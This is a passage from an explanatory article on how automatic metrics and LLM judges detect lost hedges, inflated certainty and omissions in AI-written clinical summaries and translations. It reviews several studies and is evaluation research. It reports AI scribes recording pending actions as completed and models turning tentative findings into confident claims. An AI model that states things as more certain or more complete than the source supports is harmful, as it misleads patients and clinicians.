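where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

With invented similarities, the false output might match five words at 0.98 and pair "may" with "does" at 0.70, for a recall of 0.93. The faithful output might match "the" and "scan" at 0.98, "a" with "an" at 0.95, "show" with "reveals" at 0.85, "clot" with "embolus" at 0.80 and "may" with "possibly" at 0.75, for a recall of 0.89. The gap is much smaller than with BLEU, but the false output still scores higher. Three harmless synonyms lower recall more than one harmful change does, because every word counts equally.

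Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore between the source texts and the outputs for all 12 combinations of model, task and prompt in their study. The scores ranged only from 82.0% to 86.5%, while the share of retained findings that kept their level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%.

BERTScore did reflect the difference. Across the 12 combinations, the two figures have a correlation of about 0.93, and the prompt that told models to keep hedges raised BERTScore by 1.7 to 2.5 points each time. That prompt also told models to preserve detail, which would probably raise the score even if no hedge survived. BERTScore might still help to compare two prompts over hundreds of documents. But someone who saw a score of 82% for a patient leaflet could not tell from it that most of the findings were now stated with a different level of certainty.

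Sentence embeddings have the same weakness. Belem and colleagues had two language models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more certain or less certain while changing as few words as possible. The typical similarity between the original and edited sentences stayed close to 1.

### Entailment in one direction or both

A text *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. An entailment model takes two passages and gives probabilities for three labels: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A program can score a summary by testing whether the source text entails each sentence of the summary and averaging the results.

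The table applies strict logic to changes like those in the invented scan report.

| Source text | Output | Source entails output? | Output entails source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is possibly an embolism | There is an embolism | No | Yes |
| There is an embolism | There is possibly an embolism | Yes | No |
| A repeat scan should be done within 48 hours | A repeat scan should be done | Yes | No |
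| The patient may continue apixaban unless bleeding occurs | The patient may continue apixaban | No | No |
| There is a small filling defect | There is a filling defect | Yes | No |

An entailment test checks whether the output follows from the source. It detects inflated certainty, because "has an embolism" does not follow from "possibly has an embolism." But it misses the loss of a 48-hour limit on a scan, because "needs a scan" follows from "needs a scan within 48 hours." It also misses added doubt, which could matter if a summary turned a confirmed embolism into a possible one.

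This test detects some lost qualifiers but not others. Dropping "unless bleeding occurs" from a permission makes the output permit more than the source does, so the output fails. An output that drops "within 48 hours" from a requirement passes, because the remaining requirement is weaker than the original.

Reversing the test to check whether the output entails the source detects the missing time limit, but it also fails the output that drops "small" and any other output that omits information. A 100-word summary cannot entail a 572-word report, so the reverse score would mostly measure how much the summary had cut. Under strict logic, inflated certainty also passes the reverse test, because whatever is definitely true is also possibly true.

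A trained entailment model only approximates these answers. It may well accept "there is an embolism" because most of the words match, so it may miss even the detectable errors.

Some test sets for translation metrics are one-sided in the same way. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) describes an item whose German source means "a man was murdered". The good translation is "a man died", because that follows from the source, and the incorrect one is "a man was attacked". "Died" is the better of the two, but a police report that used it would omit the crime.

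### Asking questions and checking single facts

Question-answering metrics generate questions from one text, answer them using both texts and compare the answers. The question "When should the repeat scan be done?" has the answer "within 48 hours" in the scan report and no answer in the patient's version, so the metric would detect the missing time limit. But it has to generate that question from the scan report, because questions generated only from the patient's version can test only what that version still contains.

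The program can also miss a lost hedge if its question already contains the hedge. For the question "What might the filling defect be?", the answer from the source text is "an embolism" and the answer from the output is "a clot", which a comparison that recognises synonyms counts as a match. The question "How sure is the radiologist that this is an embolism?" would expose the difference, but a program that builds its questions around nouns, names and numbers is unlikely to generate it.

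Single-fact checks split the output into short claims and calculate the share that the source text supports. The invented patient version makes three claims: the scan shows a clot, the patient will have another scan, and the patient should keep taking apixaban. A checker that rejected only the claim about the clot would give a score of 67%. Because every claim counts equally, the score would be the same if the unsupported claim were about the colour of the scanner.

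Splitting a sentence into claims can itself remove a hedge. "A small filling defect, possibly an embolism" might become "there is a filling defect", "the defect is small" and "the defect is an embolism". A program that checked the output against that list would accept "the scan shows a clot", so each claim has to keep its hedges and conditions. Belem and colleagues suggest improving their document-level test by isolating claims before comparing their certainty, but they have not tried it.

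Checkers also have to recognise a fact when it is reworded. Du and colleagues searched each output for the same term, a variant of it, or a phrase with the same code in a large medical vocabulary. A shared code can link "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction". A looser explanation such as "some fluid has collected around your lungs" might have no code, and the program would then count "pleural effusion" as omitted. This may partly explain why patient versions seemed to retain fewer findings than handover summaries.

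### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Newer translation metrics are trained models. COMET, one of the most widely used, converts the source sentence, the translation and a reference into embeddings, and a small neural network turns these into a score. Its training data included scores that people gave to earlier translations. COMETKiwi is a *quality estimation* metric, meaning that it scores translations without a reference, so a hospital could run it on a new document.

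Other metrics mark the errors. They imitate human annotators who use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which the annotator highlights each faulty passage, names the type of error and grades its severity. A common way to add up the result is

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

xCOMET is a version of COMET that predicts both the faulty passages and an overall score. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark the errors instead.

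Marked passages are much more useful for a warning than a total score. A translation with six clumsy phrases has a penalty of 6, while one that drops "unless bleeding occurs" and is otherwise perfect has a penalty of 5. The dangerous translation gets the better total, but its label shows that there is a major error and where it is.

Averages can also hide that a marker misses most errors. If it finds the only error in each of nine passages and none of the 11 errors in a tenth, its average recall per passage is 90%, though it has found only 9 of 20 errors. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation evaluators based on language models, cites this kind of averaging as a reason to report recall for severe errors separately, which is the figure to ask for when the text is safety-critical.

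### Do metrics notice a changed modal verb?

ACES is a collection of 36,476 test items, covering 146 language pairs, for finding out which translation errors a metric can detect. Each item has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric passes if it scores the good translation higher. Amrhein and colleagues report

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

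where a tie is a failure. A τ of 0 therefore means that the metric passed half the items, and the share it passed is (1 + τ)/2.

One set of items tests metrics on modal verbs in German-to-English translations. In one example, a freedom "könnte" end under a new arrangement. The reference translation has "might end", the good translation "could end" and the incorrect one "will end". In other items, the incorrect translation omits the modal verb. Amrhein and colleagues excluded sentences in which "may" gives permission, so the test does not show whether a metric would detect a change from "may continue apixaban" to "must continue apixaban".

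Modal verbs have no separate score. The items that test them are grouped with over-literal idioms and ambiguous words in a set of 10,489 "other" mistranslations. In 2022, the average τ for that set across 24 metrics was 0.331, which means that the metrics scored the good translation higher on about two items in three. BLEU's τ was −0.251, so it gave the incorrect translation the higher score more often than the good one. COMETKiwi had the highest τ at 0.637, or about 82% of items.

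Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with newer metrics in a second paper, *ACES*. The table shows some of their results, converted to the approximate percentage of items passed. "Numbers and names" also includes dates, units and nonsense words.

| Metric | Needs a reference? | Other mistranslations, including modal verbs | Numbers and names | Omitted phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
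| BLEU | Yes | 38 | 29 | 71 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 68 | 47 | 88 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 69 | 56 | 91 |
| xCOMET (ensemble) | Yes | 81 | 78 | 89 |
| COMETKiwi | No | 79 | 73 | 96 |
| MetricX-23-QE (variant c) | No | 87 | 83 | 83 |
| GEMBA-MQM | No | 56 | 65 | 64 |

The best metric improved from 82% to 87% on the group that includes modal verbs, but the average across all metrics hardly changed. GEMBA-MQM's low scores may be partly due to the rule on ties, because a metric that adds up a few penalty points often gives two translations the same total.

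These percentages overstate how well the metrics would work in a warning system. ACES pairs each incorrect translation with a correct one, and a metric passes if it scores the correct one higher, even if the scores are 0.84 and 0.83. A warning system has only one translation to score, and no threshold could reliably separate 0.83 from 0.84. Amrhein and colleagues say that a good metric should also give clearly different scores to good and incorrect translations, but they did not test this.

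A metric can also fail because its reference is ambiguous. The English "since" can mean "because" or "from the time", whereas French and German use different words for the two meanings. When the reference contained only "since", the metric needed the source sentence to tell which was meant. MetricX-23, which relies on a reference, was right on all 106 items where the answer was "from the time" and wrong on all 106 where it was "because". A human reference that uses the German "kann" for both "can" and "might" could hide a loss in the same way.

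Metrics that work without a reference translation made better use of the source. However, some of them almost always scored an untranslated copy of the source sentence above a real translation, presumably because the copy matches the source exactly. A simple check of the output's language would prevent this.

### Choosing a system and checking a sentence

*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, a journal article by Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), points out that developers usually validate metrics by averaging over large test sets, which hides each metric's strengths and weaknesses. Averages are still useful for choosing a system. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tested 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, most automatic metrics ranked Gemini first, Claude second and ChatGPT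 third, as did scores based on MQM error labels.

Judging single sentences is much harder for a metric than comparing whole translation systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's more recent metrics. In tests of how to train the scoring model, the best version matched human judgements on 56% of pairs of English–German translations of the same sentence, 69% for English–Spanish and 58% for Japanese–Chinese. Its accuracy in comparing whole systems was 87%, 78% and 93%. A good record at ranking systems is therefore weak evidence that a metric can flag individual bad translations. The lower figures don't mean that the metric would miss nearly half of all serious errors, because many of the sentence pairs were probably close in quality.

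A general language model can also evaluate translations, but it may miss the same kinds of errors that the translator makes. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, argues that a judge of translations must know the target language at least as well as the model it is judging, and that judges are least reliable in languages with little training data. Judges also tend to favour their own outputs.

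Telling the evaluator what to look for can help. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a translator model that gets a nurse's gender wrong. An evaluator may miss the error when asked for a general assessment but can find it when told to check the gender. Similarly, asking an evaluator to check that "könnte" still expresses a possibility should work better than asking it to rate the translation. But someone has to know in advance which distinctions matter, and that is more realistic for a standard consent form than for a free-text note.

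### Scoring certainty directly

Because general metrics respond weakly to hedges, some researchers have trained classifiers to score certainty alone. Belem and colleagues tested several of these on their edited scientific findings. The classifiers usually detected decreases in certainty but mostly missed increases, which are more common and more worrying.

In one case, the original said that the findings "suggested the importance" of a disease process in the liver, and the edited version said they "strongly support" it. The classifier scored the original at 0.997 out of 1 and the edited version at 0.999. Its score is the probability that a sentence belongs in the category "certain", not a measure of how certain the sentence sounds. Once that probability is close to 1, stronger wording can hardly raise it. Belem and colleagues suspect that the classifier's training data also had too few examples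 of such wording.

The same problem occurred in real clinical rewrites. A model changed "concerning for pneumonia" to "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia", and another classifier detected no difference. When asked to score each sentence from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 nano also often gave both versions the same score.

Showing a model both sentences at once worked much better. The table gives results for 100 pairs of each kind. Contradictory ratings again count as no change.

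| Judge | Decreases detected | Increases detected | Unchanged pairs reported as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88 | 80 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning before it answers | 99 | 91 | 13 |

With reasoning, the judge detected more of the real changes but raised three times as many false alarms. Belem and colleagues read some of the judge's explanations and found that it often acknowledged a difference was minimal but chose a side anyway. They used reasoning in their main study, so some of the small shifts they counted there are probably noise. For example, if a judge detects 95% of real changes and reports 13% of unchanged pairs as changed, an apparent distortion rate of 37.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 30%. This estimate is rough because the final prompt was different and included worked examples.

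### Comparing the judge with people

To validate the final judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 adults in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and excluded nine for failing quality checks. The remaining 129 each compared 20 of the 240 pairs, so each pair received about 11 ratings. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while an individual person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The best of the older classifiers scored 0.16 below the judge (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

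Even so, the judge doesn't predict the average reader's ratings very accurately, and the comparison covered only scientific findings. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings of X-ray sentences with those of patients or radiologists. Some of those ratings look wrong. One model rewrote "pericardial fluid would be difficult to exclude" as "it is difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid around the heart". The judge gave the rewrite its highest rating for added certainty, although both sentences leave open whether there is fluid.

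The human raters often disagreed with each other too. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25. Alpha is calculated as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

so they disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by answering at random. Averaging helps. If 0.25 is treated as the reliability of one rater, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) puts the reliability of an average of 11 raters at about 0.79. One reviewer's verdict on a pair is weak evidence, but the average of 11 is fairly solid.

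### What it means to say that a hedge was preserved

Confirming that certainty stayed the same is harder than detecting that it changed. Three researchers from Belem and colleagues' team, which designed the test, labelled 150 of the edited pairs. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect) was about 0.74 for pairs in which the certainty had been raised or lowered on purpose, but only 0.22 for pairs meant to have equal certainty. The judge was also inconsistent about equal certainty in these tests. It called some near-identical wordings, such as "may serve" and "could function as", equally certain in one order but not in the other.

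The claim that an output "preserves the uncertainty of the original" needs a definition. It could mean that most readers on a panel saw no difference, in which case the panel's size and level of agreement matter. It could also mean that the output uses a term from the same level of a published scale, such as the GRADE wording for evidence or the IPCC's likelihood terms. Anyone can check a term against the scale, but readers may still misunderstand it.

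The disagreement also limits which changes are worth flagging. If readers cannot agree whether "could" is stronger than "may", many of them will see a warning about that change as a false alarm. A deleted "possibly" is better to flag, because a program can show readers the missing word and they do not have to trust a certainty score.

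## Finding omissions without a human reference

A system that warns readers about lost information has to find the loss as it produces the output, before anyone has written a reference summary or translation, so it can compare the output only with the source text. Checking each claim in the output against the source can find unsupported claims, but it can't find omissions because the missing information isn't in the output to be checked.

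Omissions are also common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only five invented statements in 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts.

A human reference would not necessarily solve the problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written consultation notes with transcripts of the same consultations. They counted important differences in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in a British set and 7.1 in an American one. Missing facts were the most common problem in the British set. Some notes also overstated certainty. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

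### Why "is anything missing?" is a hard question

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested whether language models can spot missing text under almost ideal conditions. It gave 14 models original poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, along with copies missing about 10% of the lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. A simple program can do this perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

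The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6%, GPT-4o 42.0% and Mixtral 8x7B 14.7%. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

To test whether deletions in particular were hard to detect, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and asked three models to find them. All three scored about 99.5%. When the task was to find missing lines of poetry, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%.

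Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long gap is easier because a model that has started to recite the missing passage can continue, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting it. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, since five wrongly reported lines hardly affect the precision of a list that also contains 50 correct ones but halve the precision of a list with five correct ones. Either way, the result is discouraging for safety-critical text, where the omission may be a single word such as "unless".

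When the researchers put a "missing line" placeholder wherever they had deleted something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. They think models miss omissions because of *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant words elsewhere in a text. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a gap contains no words for it to pick out. The placeholder result fits this explanation without proving it. Placeholders are not a practical remedy, because a checker that knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

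### Language models as judges of clinical notes

Omissions are harder to find in summaries, which reword what they keep and so can't be compared with the source line by line. Fox and colleagues tested this case on clinical notes. An *AI scribe* is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and developers often use an LLM judge to check the drafts.

The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete according to a list of facts drawn from the consultation transcript, and the other was identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was added or altered content. They used 495 of the pairs for the main tests.

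They then built eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Every judge checked that the transcript supported the note, and half also checked that the note was complete. Each judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. It gave its answer either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight judges used the same model from OpenAI's GPT family, with reasoning switched off.

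The main measure was *paired discrimination*:

(pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) / (all pairs)

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lowest score came from a judge that checked only whether the transcript supported the note. This is unsurprising, since deleting a true statement leaves the rest of the note just as well supported. But judges that also had to check for completeness did little better.

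Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. On single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that answered yes or no flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones.

Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only approximate.

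### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the judges: widening what they checked, changing the form of the answer, asking several times, rewording the prompt, and having a program rewrite the prompt. Most changes that caught more omissions also raised more false alarms.

One judge was a prompt already in use at the researchers' company, and it contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not help. The judge then flagged 13.1% of the notes that had an omission, compared with 16.4% before. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised this to 25.6% and left false alarms at 12.1%. No other change of wording helped without adding false alarms, but the judge still missed about three in four of the notes with an omission.

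One automatically rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original in paired discrimination on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on notes the rewriting program had never seen. A hospital that tunes a checker on a few dozen notes could easily mistake the same kind of gain for a real improvement.

### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with specific ones. Their method lists the facts in the source text and then checks each one against the note, using questions like "does this note record the clindamycin allergy?"

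They tested two versions. One is a pipeline of separate calls to language models:

- One call lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note.
- Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
- Further calls check whether the note contains each fact.
- The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other version puts the procedure into a single prompt. The prompt-rewriting program had already produced this prompt during the failed experiments, but the judge could not carry out its instructions with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the judge could list the facts and check them before giving a score. The researchers flagged any note that scored below 10.

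| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge giving an overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline and the single prompt are both much better than the ordinary judges, but they still miss most omissions. They do better on critical omissions, of which the pipeline catches 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%.

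The single prompt costs about $0.05 per note and the pipeline $0.45, but the pipeline's flag is more useful because it names the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a number. A doctor who reads "the clindamycin allergy is missing" can fix the note in seconds, but one who sees a score of 9 has to reread everything to find the omission.

The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions without the list and 0.63 with it. A simpler pipeline that had to give a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.79. Reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, but with both reasoning and the list it reached only 0.70.

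These results call for caution because Fox and his colleagues designed the pipeline themselves at Composo, which builds commercial AI evaluation tools. A doctor compared ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed and sided with the pipeline every time, but that doctor was also an author of the study. The team has released the test pairs, prompts and judgements, so others can check the findings.

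The test may also favour the method, since the researchers built the notes from lists of facts. Their best answer is that a cruder fact-checking recipe, with different prompts, scored about as well as the pipeline on paired discrimination (0.80 against 0.79). But when the cruder recipe was applied to single notes with its own flagging rule, it flagged almost every complete note, because it listed many facts that no doctor would write down.

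The pipeline is weak at catching invented or altered content. A note can contain every fact on the list and also a false one, so a hospital would still need an ordinary faithfulness check.

### The scan report as a list of facts

The table shows the procedure applied to the invented scan report. The output was "The scan shows a clot. You will have another scan. Keep taking apixaban." The importance grades are illustrative.

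| Entry from the source text | Type | In the output? | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan shows a filling defect | Finding | No | Low |
| The defect is small | Detail | No | Medium |
| The suspected cause is an embolism | Finding | Yes | High |
| The embolism is possible, not certain | Epistemic modality | No | High |
| An artefact could also explain the defect | Alternative | No | High |
| The patient needs a repeat scan | Action | Yes | High |
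| Somebody still has to arrange the scan | Deontic modality | No | Medium |
| The scan should happen within 48 hours | Condition | No | High |
| The patient can continue apixaban | Action | Yes | High |
| Continuing is a permission, not an instruction | Deontic modality | No | High |
| The permission ends if bleeding occurs | Condition | No | High |

A rule that flags every missing high-importance entry would catch the five losses identified at the start, but not "filling defect".

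Separate entries for modality and conditions matter because a checker could see "clot" in the output and mark a single entry for "possible embolism" as present, even if the output left out "possible". Fox and colleagues require one fact per entry and tell the model to preserve any hedging, but they do not require a separate entry for the hedge and did not test using one.

The table also shows why average coverage is a poor basis for a flag. An output missing only the warning about bleeding would cover 10 of the 11 entries, or 91%, even though that warning is the most dangerous one to omit. Fox and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and those with an omission averaged 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

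### Facts that survive in the wrong place

Both versions fail when a fact is dropped from its proper place but remains elsewhere in the note. For example, a discharge note's medication list might read only "continue apixaban", while the instruction to stop the drug if bleeding occurs appears in a paragraph about the patient's history. A checker that searches the whole note finds the condition and raises no flag, even though a nurse who reads only the medication list would miss it.

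In Fox and colleagues' test, 57 of the 293 omissions were of this kind. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading, where a hurried reader could miss it. One could still argue that not flagging these omissions is correct, because the note contains the fact. The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately, which they have not yet tried.

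Repetition also makes any omission detector harder to test. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared more than once, and 44% of the researchers' attempts to completely remove a fact failed their checks, mostly because some trace of it remained or the note no longer read naturally.

### What happens with real AI scribes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion audit, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. The consultations were acted, simulated or written for the study, and involved no real patients. Claude Opus 5 proposed 13,678 possible errors in the 565 resulting notes and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute these, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

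Some of the errors recorded a pending or optional action as completed. A doctor said the patient still needed to arrange a heart tracing, and the note recorded it as done. Another doctor offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

That difference may come from the reviewers as much as from the scribes. When the researchers kept the model and the evidence the same but replaced a strict reviewing instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors that survived review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. An error rate for an AI scribe therefore means little without the reviewers' instructions.

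The detectors also behaved differently on these notes. In a sample of 261, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Notes from commercial scribes lack more facts than the test notes, which had only one planted omission each, so both methods found more to flag. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the strict audit had rejected. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified that omission about three-quarters of the time.

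### Learning which facts matter

A list of every fact in a hospital record would be enormous, so a detector needs a way to judge importance. Fox and colleagues gave a language model a written grading scale. Lin and colleagues trained a model on what doctors included in past summaries.

GPT-5 mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions according to whether the doctor's own summary had included its content. A smaller model then learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences it predicts a doctor would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them.

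Two doctors reviewed the detector's ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance. Neither doctor confirmed the other 4.4, on average. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

The method also misses omitted qualifiers. It counts a sentence as covered if the summary makes a related claim, even one that leaves out a value or a time. So a summary that mentioned the repeat scan without the 48-hour limit would pass. And because the model learns from past summaries, it will classify anything that doctors habitually leave out as unimportant.

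Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid searching the output at all. They change one fact in the source text and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | source text) − ℓ(summary | altered source text)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the summary. Suppose the scan report said "within two weeks" instead of "within 48 hours". A summary that says "you need another scan within two days" would become much less likely, so Δ would be large. "You will have another scan" fits both versions, so Δ would be close to zero, which suggests that the summary omits the time limit.

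The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other did not. In 24 pairs the fact was a qualification. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method correctly ranks a randomly chosen summary with the fact and a randomly chosen one without it, where 0.5 is chance. With four small open models, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only compared the texts.

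Much of that advantage may come from wording. Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less likely, and the scores fell to 0.59–0.62 after the researchers subtracted this effect. Someone also has to choose the fact in advance, so the method could test whether a known time limit survived but could not find omissions that no one had thought to check for.

### Can a model report its own omissions?

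Asking the model that wrote a summary what it left out would take fewer resources than running a separate checker. Nobody seems to have directly compared such self-reports with a separate checker's findings. The nearest evidence comes from *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can correct lists of words that match a definition.

The researchers took correct lists and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. They then asked three Qwen2.5 models to repair the lists.

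| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 86% | 38% |

The largest model restored more words, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to lists that were already complete. Some of those may have been valid words that the reference dictionary lacked.

Chen and colleagues explain the gap with a logical argument. A reviewer can test a wrong word because it is on the page, but to test a missing word, the reviewer must first think of it, as the list's author failed to do. Even a reviewer who could judge any word perfectly would need an independent record of what belongs on the list to be sure it was complete.

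The source text records the facts that a summary or translation might omit. A checker that works through it does not have to come up with the missing facts itself, which probably explains much of the success of fact-by-fact checking. A model that is only asked what it omitted may not work through the source again. If it treated a condition as unimportant while writing, it may well do the same when asked.

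Using a different model can help, but it does not solve the problem by itself. When Fox and colleagues reran two of their ordinary judges with a Gemini model, paired discrimination was 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content. One of the two judges did become usable on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones.

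The evidence therefore favours listing the facts before writing the summary, or in a separate call that doesn't include the summary. Fox and colleagues introduced their omissions after the notes were written, so a proper test of self-reports would need omissions that models made themselves.

### Turning losses into questions

A list of missing facts may be hard for a patient to use. *INFOLOSSQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) proposed presenting each loss as a question and answer. For the scan report, one pair might be "Is it certain that I have a clot?" and "No. The radiologist wrote that it was possible, and that the mark could be a fault in the image."

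The question has to make sense to someone who has read only the simplified text. "Could the filling defect be an artefact?" would fail, because the patient has never seen either term.

GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials, and annotators trained in linguistics wrote 1,000 question-and-answer pairs about what the simplified versions had lost. Of these pairs, 25.9% concerned information that had disappeared completely, and 74.1% concerned oversimplification, where something remained but had become vague or misleading. In one case, a finding that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm became a claim that it "can improve arm function". A detector that looks only for deleted sentences would miss most losses of this kind.

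Models wrote fluent questions but were unreliable at finding the losses. The simplified text already answered 46% of the questions from Llama 2 (70B) and 37% of those from Mistral (7B). It answered only 8.5% of GPT-4's questions, but GPT-4 matched only about 32% of the human questions, even counting partial matches. A pipeline that split the original into facts and checked each against the simplified text matched 43%, though it wrote far more questions than the annotators (16.5 per abstract, compared with 9.6).

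Two annotators working on the same abstract agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost information (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50), so a model that matched every question from one annotator would still miss some of the other's. The models in the study are now old, and the researchers did not test whether the questions improved patients' understanding.

### Comparing answers across a translation

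*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) uses questions to check translations for people who cannot read them. It extracts facts from an English sentence and writes questions about them. It then translates the foreign-language output back into English, answers each question separately from the original and the backtranslation, and compares the answers. If the original says to take a tablet "twice a day" and the backtranslation says "every two days", the two answers to "How often should I take the tablet?" will differ, which reveals the error.

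The score is the average similarity between the paired answers. On COVID-19 texts with planted errors, translations with spelling mistakes averaged 0.82 on a word-overlap measure, while those with an altered meaning averaged 0.50. Real errors were harder to tell apart by severity. In a set of biomedical translations annotated by professionals, sentences whose worst problem was neutral averaged 0.74, and those with a critical error averaged 0.69. That gap is too small to judge any one sentence reliably by its score.

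Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject each translation. AskQE's decisions matched the professionals' annotations 75.8% of the time, versus 68.9% for a direct comparison of the source with its backtranslation and 63.8% for xCOMET scores. These rates do not show how many of the wrong decisions accepted a dangerous translation.

AskQE had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", so it may also have trouble with hedges, which change how strong a claim is. Like other question-answering metrics, it could miss a changed hedge if its question already contained the hedge, as in "What might the drug cause?"

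### How backtranslation hides a loss

Ki and colleagues acknowledge that backtranslation is unreliable as a check on its own. They still expect that a good translation system may introduce new errors but will rarely hide existing ones. An exception is when the translation merges two meanings into one word. For example, the German "kann" can stand for both "can" and "might". If a system always translates "kann" back as "might", an original "might" comes back unchanged, and the backtranslation hides the ambiguity in the German.

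| English source | German output | Backtranslation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug might cause bleeding | Das Mittel kann Blutungen verursachen | This drug might cause bleeding | Match |
| This drug can cause bleeding | Das Mittel kann Blutungen verursachen | This drug might cause bleeding | Mismatch |

The German sentence is the same in both rows, but the check passes one translation and flags the other. If the system tended to choose "can", the results would be reversed. A match therefore shows only that the system happened to choose the author's word, not that the German reader could have recovered it.

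Translating a text back can also hide a literal error by reversing it. Google Translate turned "hold" in the instruction "hold the kidney medicine" into the Spanish for "keep". If a system translated that Spanish verb back as "hold", the English would match the original, and the doctor would approve an instruction that could lead the patient to go on taking the drug.

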